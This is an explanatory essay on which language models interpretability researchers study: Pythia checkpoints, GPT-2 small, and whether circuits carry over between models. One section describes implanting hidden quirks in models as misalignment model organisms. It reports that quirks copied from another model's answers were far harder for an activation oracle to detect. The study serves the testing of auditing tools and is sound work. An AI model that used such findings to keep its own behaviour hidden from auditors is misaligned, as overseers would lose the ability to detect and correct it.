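EleutherAI trained each Pythia model for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. It saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, once before training, ten times during the first 512 steps, when models change fastest, and once after every 1,000 steps. It trained each of the eight model sizes twice, once on a collection of English text called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models.

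Biderman and colleagues cared more about making the models comparable than about making each one as good as possible. For example, they gave every size the same arrangement of attention heads and feed-forward networks, although developers did not generally recommend it for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, a description published with the smallest model, the group retrained the whole set after noticing that an early version had used different settings for some sizes. The new models did no better on standard tests, but researchers comparing two sizes no longer have to wonder whether those settings caused the difference.

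Pythia became popular partly because it let researchers vary the stage of training and the size of the model separately, and look up exactly which text a model had seen at each point. Checkpoints were already available from another team, which had released ten new training runs of GPT-2 in 2021, each with 600 checkpoints, but in only two sizes.

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's public training data and known data order to test whether a model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears early or late in training. They found that position makes no difference. They also retrained models on the last 7% or 21% of the data after changing most of the masculine pronouns to feminine ones, which reduced the models' measured gender bias. Outsiders could not have run either experiment on GPT-2 small, because they have neither its full training data nor the order in which that data was used.

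Another experiment needed both checkpoints and models of several sizes. Models tend to answer questions better when the terms in the question appeared often in their training data, and Biderman and colleagues wanted to know when this tendency develops. The tendency appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

Other researchers have used the checkpoints to study when circuits form. Several types of attention head, including name movers, appear in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000. This is within the first 4% of training, and only about five checkpoints of each model cover it.

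### Sibling models

With only one training run of each size, researchers can't tell whether a circuit is a regular result of training or an accident of the run's seed. The seed is the number that sets the random choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, varying only the seed. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints.

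Accuracy on standard tests was generally similar among runs of the same size, except for two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, which had sudden jumps in error during training. If one of those two had been the only model of that size EleutherAI released in 2023, researchers would have had a misleading picture of a normal 410-million-parameter model.

Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Their models therefore can't show whether the effect of common terms, which appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, also depends on the random seed.

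### Missing behaviour and missing attention

Researchers cannot use GPT-2 small or Pythia to study behaviors these models lack, such as refusing harmful requests. Commercial chatbots refuse many such requests because their developers train them further after they have learned to predict text. EleutherAI did not give Pythia this extra training, so even the largest Pythia model has no trained habit of refusing. EleutherAI also warns that Pythia will not respond to a prompt as ChatGPT does. Asked how to pick a lock, Pythia might continue with another question or with the rest of an imaginary web page.

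GPT-2 small and the Pythia models also lack long reasoning. Pythia-70M solved 0.3% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test and scored 25.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. The Pythia models were trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, while current models can write far more than that before answering a single question. Acting as an agent, by using tools and correcting mistakes over many steps, requires both following instructions and keeping track of a long text.

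For other abilities, a larger model in the same family may be enough. The *Model Selection Guide* suggests Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters for studying how models recall facts, because researchers can't study how a small model recalls the Eiffel Tower's location if it can't name the city. Researchers could also train Pythia to refuse requests, since its licence allows them to modify it. That would show one way a model can refuse, though a commercial chatbot might do it differently.

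Researchers have also neglected questions that they could have answered with the standard models. Most work on the IOI circuit explains how GPT-2 small gets the answer right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the sentences it gets wrong, about 20% of the total in that study. This share is much higher than in the 2022 study, presumably because the right name had to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. Researchers could have examined these failures in 2022 with the same model and the same kind of sentences. They have similarly neglected the feed-forward networks, which Wang and colleagues left for later. Researchers can fill these gaps with more work on the same models, whereas studying refusal requires a different model or further training.

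### What researchers used in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of the models that interpretability papers use. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists more than 200 papers, but sorts them by how researchers located and altered the relevant parts of a model. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a shift towards larger models, from early work on language models, including the IOI circuit, to the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

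The closest thing to a count of model use covers AI research as a whole. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) reports an automated search of the titles and abstracts of 277,735 papers. Mentions of Meta's Llama models peaked at 2.66% of papers in late 2024, while mentions of Alibaba's Qwen rose from 0.10% in early 2024 to 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are a weak guide to interpretability because its researchers have special reasons to keep using old models, and because a paper can mention a model without experimenting on it.

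Individual studies show some of those reasons. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because it repeated a study of those two models, and added Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the results held there. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used GPT-2 small alone, partly because the IOI task is easy to score and partly to compare its findings with earlier work. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their software on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but used Llama-2-13B to study how models represent true and false statements, and Google's Gemma 2 2B to work with autoencoder features.

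Researchers with no earlier result to build on can skip the older models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) investigates how models count the letters in a word. It covers twelve Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, half of them trained to follow instructions, but not GPT-2 or Pythia. The largest has 9 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as GPT-2 small, yet the experiments ran on a workstation with a single type of graphics card.

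That study used TransformerLens, so the library no longer ties researchers to the older models. In April 2026, TransformerLens (2026) announced a version that works with 9,000 models without first converting each type to the library's own format. GPT-2 small has also lost much of its advantage in ready-made autoencoders, because Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share and explore them, now lists sets for much newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

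Pythia still seems to have plenty of users. Its smallest model was downloaded about 526,000 times in one month of mid-2026, although automated programs may account for many of those downloads. Researchers now appear to use newer models for much of the work on complex behaviour. GPT-2 small remains useful for teaching and for testing methods against a known answer, and Pythia for studying training. The newer models also become dated quickly. All twelve in the letter-counting study were released in 2024, roughly a year and a half or more before the study appeared.

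## Tests of whether findings carry over between language models

A finding about GPT-2 small is of wider interest only if other models work in a similar way. Separately trained models never end up with the same weights, so researchers comparing them must first decide what counts as a match. Studies with different standards have reached quite different conclusions about whether findings carry over.

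### Five kinds of match

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. The table illustrates them with name movers, the attention heads that copy the right name to the output in the indirect object task.

| Kind of match | What a claim of this kind would look like |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have a head that copies the name it attends to. |
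| Timing | In both, this head appears after about 5 billion tokens of training. |
| Position | In both, it is about three quarters of the way through the layers. |
| Relations | In both, it depends on signals from S-inhibition heads in earlier layers. |
| Place in weight space | In both, the numbers that make up the head's weights form a similar geometric pattern. |

Trott considers a match in function the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same. Other kinds of match make the claim more convincing, and mismatches are informative if researchers can connect them to a difference in how the models were built.

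Trott tested timing and position on a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token. Using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, Trott measured how strongly each head attended to that token at 16 checkpoints as the model processed English stories.

Heads of this kind appeared at nearly the same point in training in models of all four sizes, at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), and slightly earlier in the larger models. The average correlation between two models' development curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These figures slightly overstate the match, because any two curves that start low and rise once will be strongly correlated. The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, the head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and there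 was little consistency between sizes. The experiment shows that the heads attend to the same place, but Trott did not disable any of them to test whether they do the same job.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested function more directly in an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. For each of four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and "greater-than", they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

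Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head produced the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability late in training, just as a head six layers later was acquiring it. The model's performance hardly changed.

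Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed when the heads did. They divided the indirect object circuit into three steps, much like those in GPT-2 small. For each step, they disabled the heads that perform it and measured how much the correct name's lead over the incorrect one fell. They then divided this drop by the drop from disabling every head that could have influenced the same point. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. It stayed steady across checkpoints in models of every size from 160 million parameters up. By this measure the algorithm was stable, although at a ratio of 50% other heads could also contribute, in ways that might have changed.

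The circuits were similar but not identical. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate token heads, unlike the larger models and GPT-2 small. Some heads in GPT-2 small lowered the score of the correct name, while the corresponding heads in Pythia helped the model by lowering the score of the wrong one. Larger models also had larger circuits.

All the Pythia models in this study were trained on the same text in the same order, which might explain why their circuits formed at similar times. Trott's results make this explanation less likely, at least for simple heads, because sibling models trained on the text in different orders still developed these heads at about the same time. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of solutions.

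*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares Pythia-160M with GPT-2 small on 12 tasks. The tasks fell into similar families in both models, and tasks within a family shared components. The exception was matching people to professions, which GPT-2 small handled much like gendered pronouns and Pythia handled separately. The components that served nearly all the tasks were in the early layers of GPT-2 small but in the middle and later layers of Pythia. The measurements on Pythia were noisier, so some of the difference may come from the method.

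### How few neurons recur

Much less carries over when researchers look for matching neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward network. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seeds, and did the same for GPT-2 medium. They chose such similar models to have the best chance of finding matches.

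The researchers ran each of the five models on 100 million tokens and recorded every neuron's activity. For each neuron, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other four models. Some correlation would arise by chance among so many candidates, so they subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation they got using random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four other models, was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and an average baseline of 0.2 would qualify.

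"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" tested how many neurons are universal, meaning that they have counterparts that activate on the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium did, or 1.3%. The figure was similar for Pythia-160M but 4.2% for GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small, the favorite model of interpretability researchers, may be unusual in this respect. Someone who had studied only that model would have expected about three times as many universal neurons in the other two.

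The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter of the alphabet, others to medical text, and one is active when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study of five GPT-2 models, reports that disabling these neurons makes predictions significantly worse, and that more than 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints.

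Models can have much in common even when few of their neurons match. One model might detect commas with a single neuron while another spreads the same information over twenty, which would count as a mismatch in this test. Gurnee and colleagues also found a broader pattern that recurred in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium and, largely, in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. From about halfway through the network, more and more neurons raise the probability of a particular group of tokens, such as years, and near the end many neurons lower such probabilities instead.

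Attention heads recur across models trained from different random seeds more often than neurons do, but how consistently they recur varies by layer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 26 designs from scratch, up to the size of GPT-2 small, using 50 seeds for each of the smaller designs and 5 for each of the largest. They compared each head with those in the same layer of other models of the same design and scored its closest match by how similar the two attention patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The middle layers were the least consistent in most designs. In one eight-layer design, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

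The score is hard to interpret on its own because heads often attend mainly to the first token, and two such heads would look alike even if they had different functions. Comparisons between scores are more informative. Heads matched better when Bali and colleagues used a training algorithm that keeps weights small, although the models' predictions were about equally good either way. The shared state that the heads add to was also more consistent than the heads themselves. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that a model can replace a head without changing the overall computation.

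### From GPT-2 small to Llama

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* replicates a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues and extends it from the usual models to a newer one. Ortu and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its training. They found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives, mostly by promoting or suppressing the copied one.

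In GPT-2 small, two attention heads in the last two layers suppress copying. In the replication, multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. The replication also found a larger number of specialized heads in Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar search found only one head that strongly favored the false answer. Disabling that head, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

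Competition between copying and recall carried over to Llama, but a few heads that researchers can adjust to control the outcome apparently did not, so whether Llama has "the same mechanism" depends on which of these the phrase means. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B. The replication may have missed such heads because it estimated each head's contribution by converting the model's state partway through into a prediction, a method that earlier research suggests is unreliable in some larger models.

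Another comparison gives a reason to suspect the method. *Architecture, Not Scale* examines three types of circuit in Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and finds that circuits are more concentrated in models with grouped query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. Llama 3.1 also uses this design, which suggests that its circuits should be more concentrated than Pythia's, not less. Both results could be right, since the tasks differed.

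The replication also found a problem with the original finding in GPT-2 small. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many of these included the answer in a product name, such as "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads produced mostly true answers for three subjects, including cars and computers, but for every other subject the model still usually copied the false answer. Turning the second sentence of each prompt into a question raised the share of true answers to 50% without any change to the heads. The original finding therefore depended partly on the particular prompts used, and testing more models with the same prompts would not have shown this.

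### Circuits that depend on the prompt

Several studies in 2026 tested whether even one model has a single circuit for a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied GPT-2 small and two larger models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as by adding a third person to the indirect object sentences, and found a circuit for each variant.

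They then tested each circuit on the other variants of its task, disrupting everything in the model outside the circuit. A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 if it does no better than a model in which everything is disrupted. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

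| Model | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66 | 26 | 37 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60 | 14 | 43 | 3 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Some failures were large. In a task where Qwen had to recall which object was in which box, the circuit for the first object in the list scored 0.93 on that object but 0.27 on the eighth.

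The totals don't show which model is most consistent, because GPT-2 small could do only two of the four tasks. On those two, 3 of 10 pairs transferred both ways in GPT-2 small, 4 in Llama and 5 in Qwen. All the successes in GPT-2 small, and most in the other two, were on the task of continuing a repeated sequence. Indirect object circuits usually failed to transfer in at least one direction in all three models. GPT-2 small was a reasonable guide to the larger models in this respect, but the finding that carried over was that a circuit for one kind of sentence may not explain another.

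Models can also differ in which changes to a prompt alter the circuit they use. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect object sentence that a model answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, according to which of the two names came first. The same name mover received very different signals in the two groups, so it found the right name in different ways. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into many smaller groups, according to wording such as an opening "While" or "Then".

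Franco and colleagues also used an AI model to write short descriptions of the signals that pass between components, and tested whether each description distinguished text that produced a strong signal from random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Three models are too few to tell whether size or design caused the decline. But a researcher who tried this method only on GPT-2 small would have overestimated how well it works.

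Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a task in which a model repeats a sequence of tokens it has already seen. They divided tokens into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data, added a mixed sample, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger and used different connections, which might suggest that the models handle rare tokens differently.

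The circuits differed between bands, but a circuit from one band generally worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits, because a model often has several routes that can do the same job and the search chooses among them almost arbitrarily. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained six small models that used different components for two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

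Structural similarity is therefore a poor test of whether two circuits are the same, and grouping circuits by structure, as Franco and colleagues did, can't by itself show that their mechanisms differ. Their evidence about what the name mover head receives as input is stronger. Rai and colleagues' results are also less open to this objection because they tested whether circuits worked on other prompts. A failed transfer could still mean that one circuit is a less complete version of the other, and Rai and colleagues accept this possibility for pairs that transferred in only one direction.

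### Hidden behavior that researchers put there

Researchers also use models to test whether interpretability tools can reveal deception or other unwanted behaviors. Because they seldom have a model that they know to be deceptive, they plant a behavior in one, making it a misalignment model organism, and check whether the tool finds it.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the result depends on how a behavior is trained into a model. The researchers used harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They trained each quirk into two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and a version of Gemma 3, and made 61 altered models in all.

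The study used seven methods to train a quirk into a model. Most took a finished model and trained it further on examples of the quirk, documents describing it, or pairs of better and worse answers. The most realistic method built the quirk into the public data from a late stage of OLMo2's original training and repeated that stage, so the quirk developed alongside the model's ordinary abilities.

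A tool might find a quirk more easily just because the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of the realistic version. They then applied four tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about the numbers inside another model.

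The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. The realistic models were often among the hardest to interpret, but otherwise no method consistently made interpretation harder or easier. Researchers had expected that mixing unrelated text into the training data would hide a quirk, but it made the oracle clearly less accurate in only two of eight comparisons. It made the oracle more accurate in two and made little difference in four. The source of the examples also mattered, even when the quirk and the training method stayed the same.

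Copying a quirk from one model to another had an especially large effect on the oracle's results. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the copies, although the copies were trained to show it about as often as the models they learned from. The oracle would therefore look about two and a half times as good in a test built from directly trained models as in one built from copies. One possible reason is that direct training uses unnatural text, which leaves traces inside the model, while a copy learns only from another model's ordinary answers.

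Because a planted quirk has an artificial origin, it may not be hidden in the way a naturally acquired behavior would be. This problem is separate from whether findings carry over between default models, such as whether ordinary training produces circuits in other models similar to those in GPT-2 small. Even if every circuit in GPT-2 small existed in every other model, a planted quirk could still be too easy to find, and testing the same quirk in more kinds of model wouldn't solve this. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each behavior in several ways and matching how often the models show it.

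The quirks in the experiment are much simpler than deception, and billion-parameter models may be too small for sophisticated misbehavior. The order of the training data made little difference, but this was tested only on the cake facts, which the tools rarely found anyway. The experiment is good evidence that results from a single training method are unreliable, but it can't show which method best imitates a behavior that arises by accident.

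### The models nobody compared

Most of these studies examined models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. None examined the internals of a frontier system, such as the models behind Claude or ChatGPT, because their developers keep the weights private. Outsiders can test whether such a model completes the indirect object sentences correctly, but they can't replace the output of one of its attention heads to find out whether it uses name movers.

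*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters and finds that their circuits depend on their architecture. It speculates that, if this persists in the largest models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to analyse each model afresh. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds that the layers that represent the structure of computer code come early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model. Both results support Trott's observation that position is a poor guide, but neither paper tests whether functions carry over to models a hundred times larger.

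Closed weights explain only part of the gap. Anyone can download Llama 3 70B, and researchers could search it for the circuits they know from GPT-2 small, though this would take much more computing. But developers rarely release sibling models or checkpoints, so researchers who found a different circuit could not tell whether it came from the model's size, design, later training as a chatbot or random seed. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

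Tools that look for hidden behavior would also be harder to use on frontier models. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results when they could compare an altered model with the original. An outside auditor of a commercial system usually has no copy from before an unwanted behavior appeared, and if the behavior developed gradually, even the company may not know which checkpoint to use for comparison.

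## How far the comparison between organisms and language models holds

In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a summary of discussions among researchers at several organizations. It raised the question of which models should be the field's equivalents of the fruit fly *Drosophila* and the mouse. Conjecture argued that biologists study these species because others have already studied them in depth, so each project can build on earlier ones. Interpretability researchers had a shared subject of this kind for image classifiers, a network called InceptionV1, but not for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

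This argument better explains why biologists keep a standard species than why they adopt one, since nobody had studied the fly in depth when it first came into Morgan's laboratory. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* returned to the question of which language models to study, listed criteria for choosing them, and warned that the choice could misdirect the field. By then many researchers were already using GPT-2 small and Pythia.

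### How the usual models measure up

Conjecture wanted open models in several sizes, because large models learn more interesting things but small ones are easier to work with. It wanted training runs with different seeds, so that researchers could make statistical claims, and enough checkpoints and data for others to repeat the training exactly. It also wanted typical models, but warned that these might be harder to study. For example, networks with a component called SoLU seem easier to interpret than most, but few commercial networks have it.

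| Criterion | GPT-2 small | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Free to download, in several sizes | Yes, as one of four GPT-2 models | Yes, in eight sizes |
| Several runs that differ only in seed | Only in other teams' retrained versions | Yes, up to 410 million parameters |
| Checkpoints, training data and its order | Not from OpenAI | Yes |
| Typical of models in use | In 2019, but not now | Only partly |

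Pythia meets the first three criteria much better, but neither subject is very typical, because neither has had the extra training that chatbots get.

### What takes the place of common ancestry

Biologists can generalize from flies and mice to other animals because all animals share ancestors. Two language models trained separately have no common ancestor. If both end up with name movers, the attention heads that copy names from earlier in the text, similar training has probably led them to similar solutions, much as birds and bats evolved wings separately.

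Trott identifies a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and suggests that similarities in these could justify expecting similar circuits. GPT-2 small and Pythia have broadly similar architectures, and both learned to predict the next token. Their training data differ more. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text (Riemenschneider 2024, *GPT-2 small*), while each Pythia model processed about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 gigabytes at four characters per token.

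Species that live very differently can share inherited genes, but they are likely to evolve the same solution separately only if they face the same problem. Induction heads are a good candidate for such a solution in language models. When a token appears for a second time, they help the model predict what followed it the first time. Almost any model that predicts text would benefit from them because text repeats itself, and researchers have found them in models of many sizes. There is less reason to expect every part of the indirect object circuit to recur across models, and Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects without duplicate token heads.

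Larger models may resemble each other more than small ones do. Trott compared how attention to the previous token developed in Pythia models of different sizes, and found that the larger the two models were, the better their curves matched. This fits a hypothesis that models converge on similar internal representations as they grow and learn from more data. If the hypothesis is right, the smallest models take the least compute to study but are the least like the rest. But Trott's result is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because it covers only one simple type of attention head in models of up to 410 million parameters.

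Some language models do have ancestors, since developers usually make a chatbot by training an existing model further, starting with all of its weights. How much of the original model the chatbot retains depends on the training method. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) deliberately trained models to show demographic biases in clinical reasoning. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left the models closer to the original than training on examples to imitate. Someone who has studied the original model therefore has better grounds for claims about its chatbot than about an unrelated model of the same size.

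Trott wants a classification of language models, like a family tree of species, that predicts which models share which mechanisms. Biologists already had a rough tree when they began to compare genes across species. Interpretability researchers have a list of factors that probably matter, but no agreed way to weigh them.

### Many copies of one individual

Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same weights, and a saved model does not change. In contrast, the worm strain N2 changed during its years in laboratories, and mice of the same strain behaved differently in Edmonton and Portland. Researchers can also record or alter any number inside the model. Conjecture concluded that interpretability should meet much higher standards of evidence than biology does.

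Complete access to a network does not guarantee a correct explanation of how it works. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations or reorderings. In 2023 researchers proposed an account of the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024 others argued that this account was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

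Identical copies of a model also give researchers a sample of only one training run, however many prompts they use. Suppose a circuit arises in a share *p* of training runs. The chance that *n* runs all have it is *p<sup>n</sup>*. If a researcher finds the circuit in all *n* runs, the lowest value of *p* compatible with that result at the usual 5% threshold is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Runs examined, all with the circuit | Lowest plausible share of runs with it |
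|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |

A circuit found by studying only GPT-2 small could still be rare among language models. Checking for it in ten Pythia training runs of the same model size gives much better evidence of how common it is, but only among models with that design and training data.

### Changing subjects is cheaper, but the target moves

A fly geneticist who switches to crickets has to learn to breed them and may wait years for mutants and genetic maps. Switching language models can take much less time and effort. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* extended a study of GPT-2 small and Pythia to Llama 3.1 8B by loading all three models through TransformerLens. The practical trouble it describes came from the original study's code, which was scattered across several versions and needed substantial changes before it would run.

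Switching to another model is harder when a study needs tools made for a particular one. *Pando* (2026) tested interpretability methods on 720 models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. All were versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, chosen because it allowed quick experiments and already had autoencoders and circuit-tracing software. Researchers had been drawn to GPT-2 small for much the same reasons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, warns that the cost of training good autoencoders, and of the commercial models often used to describe their features, is a barrier, particularly for academics. Sibling models and early checkpoints are even harder to replace, because outsiders would have to repeat the training to get them.

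Biologists have one large advantage over researchers who study language models because humans hardly change. Researchers took 23 years to get from Brenner's proposal to a wiring diagram of the worm, and people in 1986 had essentially the same nervous systems as in 1963. AI companies replace their leading models within months. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in a 2020 article, quoted by Trott, that if circuits mostly differed between models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

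Whether a finding holds for new models depends on what changes. A finding about transformers may hold for many newer transformers, even larger ones with more training. Tigges and colleagues give some support for this, since the algorithms they studied persisted through training and across model sizes. A new architecture would be a harder test, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

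### Models picked for being small and free

Bolker's objection to convenient animals applies here too, because small, free models are often older and less capable than frontier models, and often lack a chatbot's extra training. Research also concentrates on English. Trott describes Pythia as a set of English models, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* found that the vast majority of the research it surveyed concerned English-language models and text. Adding another small English model would enlarge the sample without correcting these biases.

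The choice of tasks can add to the problem, because researchers need tasks that a small model can do, preferably with one-word answers that are easy to score. Conjecture reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls work on models or behaviours that seem easier to interpret "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about searching for lost keys where the light is best. If easy tasks tend to have tidy circuits, researchers will overestimate how tidy models are in general.

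Interpretability researchers can test for some of these biases more directly than biologists can. EleutherAI was able to train one model design at eight sizes on the same text, whereas nobody can breed a fruit fly that develops slowly but is otherwise the same. Developers could likewise vary the language or the later training and hold the rest constant. But training costs rise steeply with model size, so the most important comparison, with frontier models, is also the most expensive.

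Preparing a research subject can introduce bias. Wang and colleagues re-examined two public collections of misalignment model organisms and found that some training methods had made the models noticeably worse at conversation and their written reasoning less natural. Measures of this damage helped predict how well interpretability methods could recover the planted behaviour. An interpretability method's success could therefore depend partly on side effects that a naturally misbehaving model would not have.

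### Chess, the earlier *Drosophila* of AI

AI researchers had already chosen chess as their *Drosophila*. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time for chess by calling the game the *Drosophila* of AI. Physicists at his institute complained about the waste, and he eventually lost his post as director. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the comparison in print in 1973.

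The historian Ensmenger (2011) argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that chess drew AI research towards a single technique, minimax. A minimax program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to some depth, then scores the final positions. It works backwards from these scores, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose White can move a pawn or a knight. After the pawn move, Black can reach positions worth +3 or −2 to White, and after the knight move, +1 or 0. Black would choose −2 after the pawn move and 0 after the knight move, so White should move the knight.

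No program can search a whole game this way. With about 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns, there are more than 10<sup>132</sup> possible sequences. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to limit the search. A "Type A" program searches nearly every line to a limited depth, while a "Type B" program follows only promising lines, as good human players do. Shannon preferred Type B but worked out Type A in detail.

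Type A won because it was easy to program and modify, and it improved automatically with each faster computer. By 1976 one version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, compared computer chess to what genetics would be if geneticists had devoted themselves since 1910 to breeding racing flies, when "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

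Ensmenger gives strong evidence that tournaments narrowed computer chess, because they rewarded winning and no other method won as reliably as brute-force search. His evidence also suggests that being able to switch methods easily offers limited protection against narrowing, since chess programmers could have rewritten their software at any time but rarely did. His evidence is weaker for AI as a whole. He mentions hundreds of papers on computer chess but does not compare them with the rest of the field, and other researchers were meanwhile working on language and expert systems. It is also unclear whether Type B programs would have revealed much about human thought if more people had worked on them.

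Defenders of chess think the narrowing was useful. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's notes that tournament players have numerical ratings, which can also measure the progress of machines. Ensmenger agrees that few other areas of AI had such a clear measure, and that it helped the field when funding fell in the 1970s. A passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *How Teaching Machines To Play Chess Cracked The Code To Artificial Intelligence* goes further, claiming that giving up human-like thinking for fast calculation on narrow tasks later proved useful in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. That may be true of the general attitude, but minimax itself had little to do with self-driving cars.

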